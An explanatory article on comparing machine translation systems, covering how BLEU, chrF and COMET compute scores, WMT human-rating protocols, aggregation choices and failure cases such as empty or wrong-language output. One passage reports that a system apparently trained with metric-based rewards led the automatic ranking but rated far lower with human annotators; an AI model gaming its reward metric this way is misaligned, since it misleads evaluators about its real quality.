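# When BLEU and COMET disagree about which translation system is better

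## How two translation systems are compared

Machine translation is translation by software, which may be a dedicated translation model, a general-purpose language model instructed to translate, or an online service. Researchers who study evaluation call all of these "systems". To compare two systems, they usually rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that give translations numerical scores. BLEU, the best-known of the older metrics, counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with a human translation of the same text. COMET is the most widely used of the newer metrics, which are neural networks that learn from human ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation.

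BLEU and COMET sometimes rank the same two systems in opposite order. A statistical test may also find a difference between the systems in one metric's scores but not in the other's. The comparison has several steps, and a choice at any of them can change the result.

### From source texts to a score difference

A comparison begins with a test set, a collection of texts in the source language. The best-known test sets come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers assemble new texts for each edition to minimise overlap with the systems' training data. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers aimed for about 9,000 words in each of several domains, such as news, fiction, social media threads and speech transcripts. They took only texts first written in the source language,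 because translated text differs from original writing in ways that can distort an evaluation. For news, speech and social media, they also used a model that estimates from the source text alone how hard a passage is to translate, and kept the hardest documents.

Systems A and B then translate every text in the set. The amount of text they receive at a time can matter. In 2025 the organisers asked each language model to translate a whole document at once, and switched to one paragraph at a time when the model lost the paragraph breaks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated about 95% of the material as whole documents and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B only 27%, so the two models worked with different amounts of context.

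Many metrics also need a reference, a human translation with which to compare the output. WMT's sponsors paid professional agencies for theirs in 2025. A reference is only one of many acceptable translations, and not always the best. When annotators rated the references in the same way as the systems' translations, the human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. References are also becoming scarcer. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in the 2026 edition would have no human reference, which rules out BLEU for those pairs and leaves quality estimation, which scores a translation from the source text alone.

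The metric now gives each system a score. Some metrics score the test set piece by piece, and the researcher averages the results; BLEU normally pools its counts over the whole test set and produces one number at the end. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the difference that papers report. An invented test set of four short texts shows the arithmetic:

| Text | System A | System B | A minus B |
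|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Average | 74.25 | 72.25 | 2 |

System A is ahead by two points, although B did better on one text. The last column matters more than the averages for judging whether A's lead could be due to chance.

### Segment, document and system level

A segment is the unit of text that a metric or an annotator scores at one time. For most of the field's history, a segment was a sentence. In the WMT25 test sets, it was one or more paragraphs, usually around 100 words. The English news set, for instance, had 14 articles with 94 segments and 364 sentences. Segment-level scores help locate where a system fails, but a single score is noisy.

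A document-level score covers a whole article, story or thread. It can be the average of the document's segment scores, or the document can be scored as one long text. An average of segment scores can miss a change in the spelling of a name halfway through a story, since each segment may look fine in isolation.

The system-level score, the number in most headline tables, summarizes the whole test set in one number per system. Kocmi and colleagues computed it in 2025 as the plain average over all segments, for both human ratings and automatic metrics. That gives long documents more weight than short ones. The four domains common to the English source texts contained 332 segments. Two chapters of a single amateur story made up 85 of these, about a quarter of the weight, while each of the 62 speech clips was one segment. Averaging within each domain or document first would be just as defensible,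 and could reverse the ranking of two systems with different strengths.

### How people rate translations

Researchers judge automatic scores against human ratings, which are collected under protocols that differ in cost and in what annotators have to do. In early WMT campaigns, annotators gave separate marks for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well), and in later ones they ranked several outputs against one another. Most human ratings in current research come from three protocols.

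Direct assessment is the simplest form of human evaluation. An annotator reads a translation and gives it one score from 0 to 100. WMT made it the official method in 2017 and added descriptions of points on the scale in 2022. Any competent bilingual speaker can do it quickly. However, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Error Span Annotation* that the scores vary so much that organisers have to collect many per system to get a stable average. The method also doesn't record what was wrong with a translation.

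Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a human evaluation protocol in which a trained professional marks every error in a translation, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades it as minor or major. A formula then converts these marks into a score. In a common version, each major error subtracts five points and each minor error one, so a flawless segment gets 0 and there is no lower limit. Length distorts this score. A segment with two major errors gets −10, and two copies of it pasted together get −20, though the quality is the same. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM rating can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as direct assessment.

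Paying more for professional evaluators can change how systems rank. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to evaluate top systems from WMT 2020, with the full document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers and clearly favoured human translations over machine output. Some automatic metrics even did better than the crowd workers.

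Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is a compromise between the two. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categorising them, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still visible. In the ESA experiments, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data into a form, and the annotator gave it 70. A translation of a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard changed the collards to cabbages and the chard to lard, and got 17. To test the protocol, Kocmi and colleagues had annotators re-rate English-to-German output from WMT 2023, covering 12 systems and a human reference. The ESA scores put 94.9% of the 78 pairs in the same order as an independent, high-quality MQM campaign. A new round of MQM by other professionals reached the same figure, but needed more time and specialised staff.

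The newest variant, contrastive ESA, shows the annotator several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also ties the scale to descriptions. A score of 85 or above means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or below means that someone has to translate the text again. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. That is still a wide gap between professional translators on a 100-point scale, so human evaluation depends on averaging many ratings.

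### What WMT does

WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later. Its core is a set of shared tasks, competitions in which everyone works on the same data. In the general translation task, the organisers release source texts, participants send back translations before a deadline, and the organisers evaluate them all in the same way. The 2025 edition included 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the other 24 were language models and online services whose output the organisers collected themselves.

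The official ranking is based on human ratings. Annotators could not rate 60 systems in every language pair, so the organisers of the 2025 task first combined several automatic metrics into one score and used it to pick about 18 systems per pair. Annotators then rated those systems on half of the test set, mostly with ESA but with MQM in two pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gave the automatic ranking in advance, warned that it could favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that the more reliable human ranking would replace it. Only systems that were not selected for human rating kept their automatic rank as the official result.

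For 2026, WMT planned to have humans rate every submission except obviously broken ones, using a contrastive protocol and no preliminary automatic ranking. A sampling scheme would make this affordable. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) develops the idea behind such schemes, which is that annotators spend more time on the systems near the top, where the order is hardest to establish, and less on those that are clearly worse.

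A separate WMT task evaluates the metrics. Participants submit programs that score translations, and the organisers rank these programs by how closely their scores follow human ratings, both segment by segment and for the whole test set. Under the WMT (2026) rules, the human ratings come from contrastive ESA.

### Three questions behind one difference

A claim such as "system A beats system B by two points" can answer three different questions, and readers easily mistake one answer for another.

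Anyone who scores the same outputs with the same metric and averaging rule will get the same result, but that result holds only for that metric. System A can lead on BLEU and system B on COMET without a mistake in either calculation.

Would the gap survive a different sample of texts? A test set is a small selection from everything the systems might have to translate, and A may have been lucky in the selection. A simple model that Zouhar and colleagues use for allocating annotators' time helps here. It treats the score of system A on text x as a sum of three parts:

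score(x, A) = quality(A) + difficulty(x) + noise(x, A)

A hard text lowers both systems' scores. When A and B translate the same text, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of difficulty and leaves the difference in quality plus the difference in noise. In the invented example above, A's scores range from 55 to 90, while the differences between the systems stay between −1 and 5. If difficulty has variance D, noise has variance N, and there are n independent texts, the average difference has variance 2N/n. The variance would be 2(D + N)/n if each system translated a separate set of n texts. Careful comparisons therefore pair the scores text by text. Paired significance tests also use this pairing to estimate whether chance in the choice of texts could explain the average difference.

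Whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant depends on how consistently one leads from segment to segment, so the gap between their average scores is a poor guide. In the 2025 results for English to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 90.3 and Wenyiil 89.5, but the organisers' test found no significant difference. For English to Chinese, the top two systems averaged 88.4 and 88.2, and the difference was significant.

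Resampling cannot show whether the higher-scoring system translates better. If a metric rewards something that readers do not care about, it will do so on every sample, and the gap between the systems will look stable. In the 2025 task, for example, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on the Hunyuan language model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human annotators put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs they rated, and Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably lower overall. For English to Estonian, they rated Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.8 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 70.3. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the cause is Shy-hunyuan-MT's training, which used automatic metrics of the same kind as a reward.

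Human ratings come closest to showing which system is better, but they can also be wrong. A researcher with translation experience rechecked part of the English-to-Serbian results and found that annotators had marked every word of some segments as an error only because the text was in Latin script and the task called for Cyrillic. The scores for these segments ranged from 10 to 90. Two of the four affected systems were poor, but the other two should probably have scored higher.

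## Word overlap with a reference: what BLEU measures

In 2002, a human evaluation of translation systems could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to know every day whether their latest change had helped. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and two IBM colleagues (2002) proposed a cheap substitute for human judges, which they named the "bilingual evaluation understudy", or BLEU. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Researchers still use their formula almost unchanged.

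### The formula

BLEU calculates the fraction of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the system's output that also occur in the reference, for each n from 1 to 4. These four fractions are the precisions p₁ to p₄. Single-word matches mostly show that the vocabulary is right, and longer matches show that the words are in a natural order.

BLEU credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because every word in it appears there. Ignoring case, "the" occurs twice in the reference, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/7.

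BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product. Precision falls steeply as n grows, so in an ordinary average the single-word precision would outweigh the precisions for longer runs.

A system could still raise its precision by leaving out whatever is hard to translate. The brevity penalty (BP) counters this by comparing c, the length of the output in words, with r, the length of the reference:

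BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Output that is 10% shorter than the reference loses about a tenth of its score. BLEU has no separate penalty for output that is too long, because the extra words already lower the n-gram precisions.

BLEU adds up the n-gram matches and the n-grams across the whole test set, then divides the first total by the second. It also sums the lengths before computing the brevity penalty, because a separate penalty for each sentence would be harsh on short sentences, where one missing word is a large share of the length.

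### One sentence, several translations

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Friday evening". Here are three invented translations, with their scores:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the new budget on Friday evening | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 66.1 |
| On Friday night the panel passed the new budget | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 19.1 |
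| the new budget on Friday evening | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 60.7 |

The first translation gives the opposite of what happened and gets the highest score. The product of its precisions is 0.190, and the fourth root of that is 0.661. The second translation is correct but scores less than a third as high. The third leaves out who did what and still scores 60.7 after the brevity penalty.

The correct translation has no four-word run in common with the reference, so its four-word precision is zero, which would make the whole product zero. SacreBLEU, the most common program for computing BLEU, avoids this by smoothing, which means replacing the zero with a small number. By default, its code (*bleu.py*) replaces the first zero precision with one divided by twice the number of n-grams, here 1/12. Its two other smoothing methods give the same sentence scores of about 13 and 27. The choice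 hardly matters on a test set of ordinary size, because some four-word runs almost always match.

SacreBLEU is also case-sensitive by default, so "On" at the start of the second translation does not match "on" in the reference. Ignoring case would raise the score from 19 to about 23.

How much a wrong word lowers the BLEU score depends on its position in the sentence. Replacing "evening" with "morning" at the end leaves a score of 86.3, because few n-grams contain the last word. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" lowers the score to 66.1, because more n-grams contain that word. Replacing "approved" with "passed", which keeps the meaning, removes the same matches and also gives 66.1. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a clearly inferior translation containing the word "rhododendron" scores the same as a better one.

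BLEU measures closeness to one particular wording. Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgement. For example, BLEU heavily penalizes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if the reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected these differences to average out over a large test set, because BLEU scores all systems the same way and the references come from translators with different styles.

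High BLEU scores are also rare, even for human translators. On the 500 Chinese sentences in the original experiments, a native English speaker's translation scored 25.7 on today's 100-point scale, and the best of three commercial systems scored 9.3.

### More than one reference

BLEU can use several references at once. An n-gram in the output then counts as a match if any reference contains it, up to the highest number of times it occurs in a single reference. The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output. BLEU has this penalty instead of a measure of recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, because a good translation shouldn't include every word from several references. If three translators chose "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", a good translation should use only one of them.

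Adding the reference "The panel passed the new budget on Friday night" to the example raises the correct translation's BLEU score from 19 to 51. The wrong translation, which reverses the meaning, still scores higher than the correct one. Its score stays at 66 because the second reference doesn't change its matches.

Adding references raises almost every BLEU score, which makes scores hard to compare between test sets with different numbers of references. The native speaker scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. An online system's English-to-Finnish output at WMT 2017 scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Extra references do not necessarily improve the metric. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that BLEU with several references agreed with human ratings no better than BLEU with one.

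### Tokenisation and SacreBLEU

Before a program can count words, it has to split the text into them. This step, called tokenisation, separates punctuation from words, for instance, and may split compounds such as "rich-text". Splitting the reference differently changes the n-grams to match, so the same translation can get a different score.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much preprocessing changes BLEU by scoring one online system's output under different settings. For German to English, a widely used tokeniser gave 31.2 and WMT's own scoring script gave 33.0. That 1.8-point gap was larger than many of the improvements reported in papers at the time. Replacing rare words with a placeholder, a common trick in older systems, raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4 when Post applied it to the reference as well. Comparing a new system's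 score with one copied from an older paper could therefore show or hide a gain for reasons unrelated to translation. Four of the seven influential papers that Post checked did not make clear how BLEU was calculated.

Post's remedy, SacreBLEU, downloads the standard test sets, so researchers never handle the references, and applies the same tokenisation to the reference and the system's plain-text output. It also prints a signature that records the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the version. Two BLEU scores on the same test set are comparable if their signatures match.

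The default tokeniser does not suit every language. Japanese puts no spaces between words, and in SacreBLEU's documentation the same Japanese output scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with a Japanese one. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, written labels for signs. The default tokeniser splits a label such as "HAMBURG1*" in two and counts the asterisk as a word. One output scored 10.18 when the program left the labels whole and 25.61 when it split them, partly because the asterisks matched.

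### Characters instead of words: chrF

Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It compares runs of characters, which in SacreBLEU's default version are one to six characters long and leave out spaces. It needs almost no tokenisation and gives partial credit for related word forms. BLEU treats "approves" and "approved" as different words, but chrF gives the pair about 80 out of 100 because they share most of their character runs, from seven of eight single letters to two of three six-letter runs. This partial credit makes chrF attractive for languages such as Finnish, where a word takes many endings.

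chrF uses recall as well as precision. P is the share of the output's character runs that occur in the reference, R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, and the program averages each over the six lengths before combining them:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

chrF's default β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision. Omissions lower recall directly, so chrF needs no brevity penalty. It still compares the output with one wording, so a synonym with different letters, such as "passed" for "approved", adds little to the score.

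### Pooled counts and averaged scores

Researchers can also compute BLEU for each segment and average the results, as they do with COMET. Pooling and averaging can put different systems ahead. In this invented test set, the percentages are one-word precisions only:

| System | Segment of 10 words | Segment of 90 words | Pooled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 matches (90%) | 45 matches (50%) | 54% | 70% |
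| B | 5 matches (50%) | 54 matches (60%) | 59% | 55% |

Pooling gives each word the same weight, so the long segment decides and B wins. Averaging gives each segment the same weight, and A wins. If segment i has wᵢ words and mᵢ matches, and the test set has n segments and w words in all, the two results are:

Pooled = Σ (wᵢ/w) × (mᵢ/wᵢ)

Average = Σ (1/n) × (mᵢ/wᵢ)

The geometric mean and the brevity penalty make full BLEU slightly more complicated, but it favours long segments in the same way. The same choice arises when BLEU is computed on whole documents, where the units are far fewer and longer.

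Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, tested both methods on output from WMT 2023, comparing the resulting system scores with MQM ratings for three language pairs and with direct assessment for eight. A correlation of 1 means the metric and human scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

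| Metric | MQM, pooled | MQM, averaged | Direct assessment, pooled | Direct assessment, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.425 | 0.776 | −0.006 | 0.729 |
| chrF | 0.392 | 0.806 | 0.285 | 0.802 |

A version of COMET that needs no reference reached 0.923 and 0.926. Averaging therefore closed most of the gap between the overlap metrics and COMET, and Cavalin and colleagues told researchers to stop pooling.

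Their pooled scores look suspiciously low, however. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations of 0.917, 0.769 and 0.734 for pooled BLEU, computed with SacreBLEU on the three MQM pairs. The mean is 0.81, almost twice the 0.425 in the table and slightly above the figure for averaged BLEU. The two studies disagree only on the pooled results. For chrF, the WMT organisers averaged segment scores, and their mean correlation of 0.82 is close to the 0.806 that Cavalin and colleagues found with the same method.

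A check inside the experiment supports the same conclusion. Cavalin and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of segments from each test set, computed pooled BLEU on each sample, and took the mean. That mean should nearly equal the pooled score of the full set. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the mean is 22.669 and the full-set score is 22.675. But across the experiment's 492 sets of output, the two correlated at only 0.53. The researchers also found that pooled scores on 100 segments were hardly more reliable than scores on one. A programming error that computed the pooled score from a single segment would produce this pattern, though the published numbers cannot prove there was one. Pooling and averaging do weight segments differently, but the evidence that averaging makes BLEU much better is weak.

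Averaging has the practical advantage of giving one score per segment, so a researcher can calculate a standard deviation directly from those scores. With pooled BLEU, the researcher has to resample repeatedly to estimate how much the score varies.

### Why researchers still use BLEU

Cavalin and colleagues found BLEU in 341 of 345 translation papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2020 and 2023, and COMET in 36. Habit explains part of this, but BLEU also has advantages, such as letting anyone trace a score back to the n-grams that produced it. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) contrast this with neural metrics, whose training data can introduce biases that are hard to diagnose.

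BLEU also takes little compute and needs no training data, only a reference and a suitable tokeniser, so it can be used for thousands of languages that neural metrics do not cover. With the same signature and reference, an output will get the same BLEU score in ten years, while a neural metric's scores can change with each newly trained version.

Kocmi and colleagues still advise against BLEU, arguing that relying on it alone led developers to reject better systems. They recommend COMET as the main metric and chrF as the second. The example with "rejected" shows that a score can be traceable and still measure quality poorly.

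Chance differences in wording cancel out only if the systems stray from the reference about equally often for harmless reasons. If system A stays close to the source's word order, as many human translators do, and system B rephrases freely, A will gain a little in many segments, and a larger test set won't remove that advantage.

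## Predicted human ratings: what COMET measures

Researchers at Unbabel, a translation company, introduced COMET in 2020 as a framework for training metrics that predict human ratings. The name therefore covers a family of models that can give the same text different scores.

### From three texts to one number

COMET takes the source text, the system's output and the reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, divide the calculation into four steps:

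1. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, encodes each text separately. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It accepts at most 512 tokens at once, which matters for long documents.
2. Pooling reduces these vectors to one per text. The language model has many layers, each with its own vector for every token. COMET takes a weighted average over the layers, then a plain average over the tokens. This gives a vector s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference.
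3. COMET joins the output and reference vectors to four comparisons:

   x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The sign ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied number by number, and the bars give the size of the difference at each position. If h begins with 0.9 and r with 0.7, the first product is 0.63 and the first difference is 0.2.
4. A small neural network turns the 4,608 numbers in x into one score. In recent versions the score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

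XLM-RoBERTa learned from ordinary text in about a hundred languages by filling in hidden words. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. COMET is then trained on translations that people have rated, to minimize the squared difference between its score and the human rating. This training changes only the small network at first. Later it also changes the language model, but more slowly, so that the model does not lose what it learned before.

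The source vector s does not appear in x on its own. Adding it improved agreement with people in only eight of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those eight, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The source still enters through the comparisons, but it has little influence. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) replaced either the source or the reference of a good translation with one from an unrelated example. For German to English, a wrong source lowered the mean COMET score from 89.0 to 84.6, and a wrong reference lowered it to 42.8. The reference had the larger effect in 99.54% of the examples.

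Gain and his co-authors conclude that metrics should judge meaning mainly against the source. The test measures how much COMET relies on the reference. That reliance is reasonable when the reference is right, because a match with a correct translation is good evidence of quality. It becomes a problem when the reference is wrong or too specific. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference says it is Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity may score lower even though it is faithful to the source.

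COMET depends less on the reference's exact wording when it ranks systems. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored English-to-German systems against the usual WMT references and then against heavily paraphrased ones. The scores fell sharply, but the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

### The budget example again

With "The committee approved the new budget on Friday evening" as the reference, BLEU scored a translation in which the committee rejected the budget higher than the correct "On Friday night the panel passed the new budget". COMET uses vectors instead of looking for shared runs of words. "Panel" and "committee" occur in similar contexts, as do "passed" and "approved", so the vector for the correct translation should be close to the reference's. The training data also contains many free translations that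 annotators rated highly, so COMET should give the paraphrase a good score.

COMET's score for the translation with "rejected" is harder to predict. "Approved" and "rejected" also occur in similar contexts, so their vectors may be similar, and the wrong word is one of nine in the average. The language model uses context, so "rejected" also changes the vectors of the words around it. But the score will only drop far enough if the training ratings taught the network that such a small difference can ruin a translation. Zouhar and his co-authors cite earlier work that found COMET insensitive to numbers, and a wrong number is a similar error, since changing one token changes the meaning. COMET will probably rank the two translations in the opposite order from BLEU, but with a smaller gap than a human annotator would leave.

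The third candidate, "the new budget on Friday evening", omits the subject and verb, so its vector lacks their contribution. Annotators penalise omissions like this, and COMET has had the chance to learn that from their ratings.

### Which model, trained on which ratings

A COMET model predicts the kind of rating it was trained on. Rei and colleagues trained three models. The first was trained on 173,000 translations of technical texts, with a record of how much an editor had to change each one. The second was trained on only 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM ratings and did about as well. The third was trained on pairs of WMT translations in which annotators had rated one clearly higher, and it was usually the best. When the ratings of two English-to-German translations differed by more than 25 points, this model ranked the higher-rated one first about 71% of the time, and BLEU did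 so 62% of the time. For English to Czech, the figures were 80% and 68%.

*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes models with the same basic design. Many papers now use the COMET-22 version, whose full name is wmt22-comet-da. The "da" stands for direct assessment, the kind of rating the model was trained to predict. CometKiwi, also released in 2022, is the quality estimation variant, which needs no reference.

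Later metrics change the language model, the training ratings or the question:

| Metric | Takes | Learned from | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | direct assessment | one score |
| CometKiwi | source, output | direct assessment | one score |
| xCOMET | source, output, optional reference | direct assessment and MQM | a score and marked errors |
| MetricX-25 | source, output, reference | direct assessment and MQM | one score |
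| PEAR | source, two outputs | differences between human ratings | which output is better, and by how much |

xCOMET uses much larger versions of XLM-RoBERTa and marks the words it counts as errors, which gives a researcher something to check. MetricX comes from Google. Its 2025 version builds on the language model Gemma 3 and learned from WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. In MetricX-24, a lower score is better, an easy thing to miss when reading a table that also reports COMET.

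Newer metrics do not always match human scores better than older ones. *VakyArth* (2026) compared three metrics with human scores for 416 translations in four Indian languages. COMET-22 had a rank correlation of 0.860 with the human scores, ahead of xCOMET at 0.792 and MetricX at 0.788. Each language had only one rater, so the order of the three metrics is uncertain.

General-purpose language models can also score translations when given the source, the translation and scoring instructions. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each segment without listing errors or giving reasons. Scoring the official WMT 2026 data took 68 million input tokens. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but that older metrics that use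 a reference translation did better on single segments. Large models may soon be unnecessary, since the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the 2026 findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

PEAR (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) is the closest fit for comparing two systems. It is trained to predict how much better one translation of a segment is than another, and to reverse the sign of its score if the two swap places. A score of zero means the two translations are equally good. On WMT 2024 data, PEAR did better than metrics with the same language model and training data that scored one translation at a time. It also beat far larger metrics, including some that use a reference. However, it cannot score a single system on its own, and comparing many systems takes many pairs. *COMET-poly* (2025) still scores one translation at a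 time, but shows COMET another translation of the same source. Adding one translation raised the correlation with human ratings of segments from 0.079 to 0.118.

### What a score of 80 means

COMET has no fixed point like a BLEU score of zero, which means that output and reference share nothing. When Zouhar and his co-authors gave COMET-22 an empty file in place of English-to-German translations, the average score was 33.5. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source scored 37.3, and the same sentences with the words shuffled scored 24.4. A real online system scored 83.7, so scores for useless to good translations mostly fall between about 30 and 85.

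Scores also depend on the translation direction. The average human rating in WMT data ranges from 51 for German-to-Czech translations to 91 for Hindi-to-Bengali ones, because the systems, texts and annotators differed. COMET learns these averages. When Zouhar and his co-authors retrained it without the lowest quarter of the English-to-German ratings, its average score for one fixed set of German translations rose from 77.0 to 79.0. In another experiment, they put the year of the data in front of each training translation. The same test translations then averaged 73.7 with 2019 in front of them and 74.9 with 2021.

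A COMET score of 80 for English to German is therefore hard to compare with an 80 for English to Chinese, and an average over several directions mixes different scales. Zouhar and his co-authors recommend also reporting the number of directions in which one system beats the other. Within one direction and test set, the same shift in scale applies to both systems, so it affects their ranking much less than the size of the gap between their scores.

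The size of the gap between two systems' COMET scores is hard to interpret. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, scored Japanese-to-Chinese systems whose output ranged from nonsense to good. The good systems' COMET-22 scores fell within a small part of the metric's range, while their chrF scores were spread more evenly. A one-point lead on COMET may therefore reflect a larger difference in quality than a one-point lead on chrF or BLEU.

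Later work has tried to make the scores easier to interpret. The online tool mt-thresholds relates a difference in metric scores to the chance that human annotators would notice a difference between the translations. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) evaluates metrics by precision and recall on practical tasks, such as filtering out bad translations. The 2025 metric rankedCOMET replaces scores with ranks within each language pair. This removes differences in score range between language pairs, but it does not show whether the top-ranked translation is good enough to use.

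### Empty output and the wrong language

COMET gives an empty translation about a third of the full score, so it penalizes a system too little for sometimes returning nothing. Suppose a system leaves 5% of segments empty and averages 85 on the rest. If each empty segment gets 33, the overall average falls by 2.6 points. It would fall by 4.25 if each got zero, as a human annotator would give. An empty line scored higher than a real translation in one of 550 German-to-English segments with COMET-22 and in eight with CometKiwi.

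Output in the wrong language can score higher still. This is what Zouhar and his co-authors got from COMET-22 when the task was English to Russian:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 85.3 |
| Ukrainian translation | 79.7 |
| Chinese translation | 53.6 |
| Unrelated but fluent Russian | 46.3 |
| Nothing | 31.6 |

The encoder places translations with similar meanings near one another, even when they are in different languages, and nothing in COMET's design checks the language. CometKiwi is more vulnerable to this problem because it has no reference to show which language the researcher wanted. The recommended fix is to detect empty and wrong-language segments with a separate program and set their scores to zero before computing the average. A low BLEU or chrF score is another warning sign, because text in the wrong language shares few words with the reference. But a high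 COMET score with a very low BLEU score could also mean good paraphrasing.

Newer metrics can also score wrong-language or empty output too highly. Knowles and colleagues took 18 Japanese segments meant to be translated into Chinese and compared a translation entirely in English with one that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi scored the all-English version higher 17 times, and MetricX-25 did so 16 times. COMET-22 always scored the mixed version higher, but it had the advantage of a Chinese reference that shared text with that version. MetricX-25 gave empty output scores around the middle of its range. A metric based on prompting Gemma 3 correctly gave the lowest possible score to text invented for an empty source, but it scored some empty translations of real segments in the top half of its range.

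A language check can also be built into the score. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study covering 1,600 languages, tested this. For translation between low-resource languages, which have little available text, the best reference-based metric with a language adjustment reached a rank correlation of 0.473 with human ratings, against 0.453 for the best one without the adjustment. Between high-resource languages, the adjusted metric was slightly worse, at 0.569 against 0.588. Closely related varieties are harder to handle. Annotators penalised translations into Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and none of the automatic metrics reflected this.

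### Software and precision

The same COMET model can give different scores with different versions of the software. Zouhar and his co-authors scored one system's output using COMET-22 with two versions of Unbabel's software. For English to German, the score rose from 79.6 with the old version to 83.7 with the current one. For English to Chinese, it fell from 91.1 to 86.2. A user could get the old version without knowing it, because the installer chose it automatically on computers with Python 3.7.

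Numerical precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each value, affects COMET's results only when it is very low. Going from 32 to 16 bits made no meaningful difference to the scores and roughly halved the scoring time for English to German on a GPU. Using 8 bits on a CPU raised the average English-to-German score from 82.2 to 85.2 and made the system rankings unreliable. COMET put 88.5% of system pairs in the same order as human annotators at 32 bits but only 38.5% at 8 bits, below the 50% expected by chance.

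"Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET" introduces sacreCOMET, a counterpart to SacreBLEU that prints a signature with the Python and COMET versions, the precision and the model. Of the 417 papers it examined, 50 did not name the COMET model they used, so readers cannot reproduce those scores or compare them with others. BLEU allows several references, but COMET accepts only one. The paper tested three ways of combining COMET scores from two references, and none was consistently better than using a single reference.

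### Languages and scripts with few training ratings

COMET learns to predict human ratings only from the languages, texts and systems in its training data. In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues found that some neural metrics did slightly worse for target languages in non-Latin scripts, while chrF did better. *Omnilingual MT* reports a larger drop for CometKiwi, whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.541 between high-resource languages and 0.325 between low-resource ones. The WMT 2026 programme on Machine Translate also lists Isaac Thompson's paper *AmanaMT: Translation Direction Predicts Automatic Metric Reliability*.

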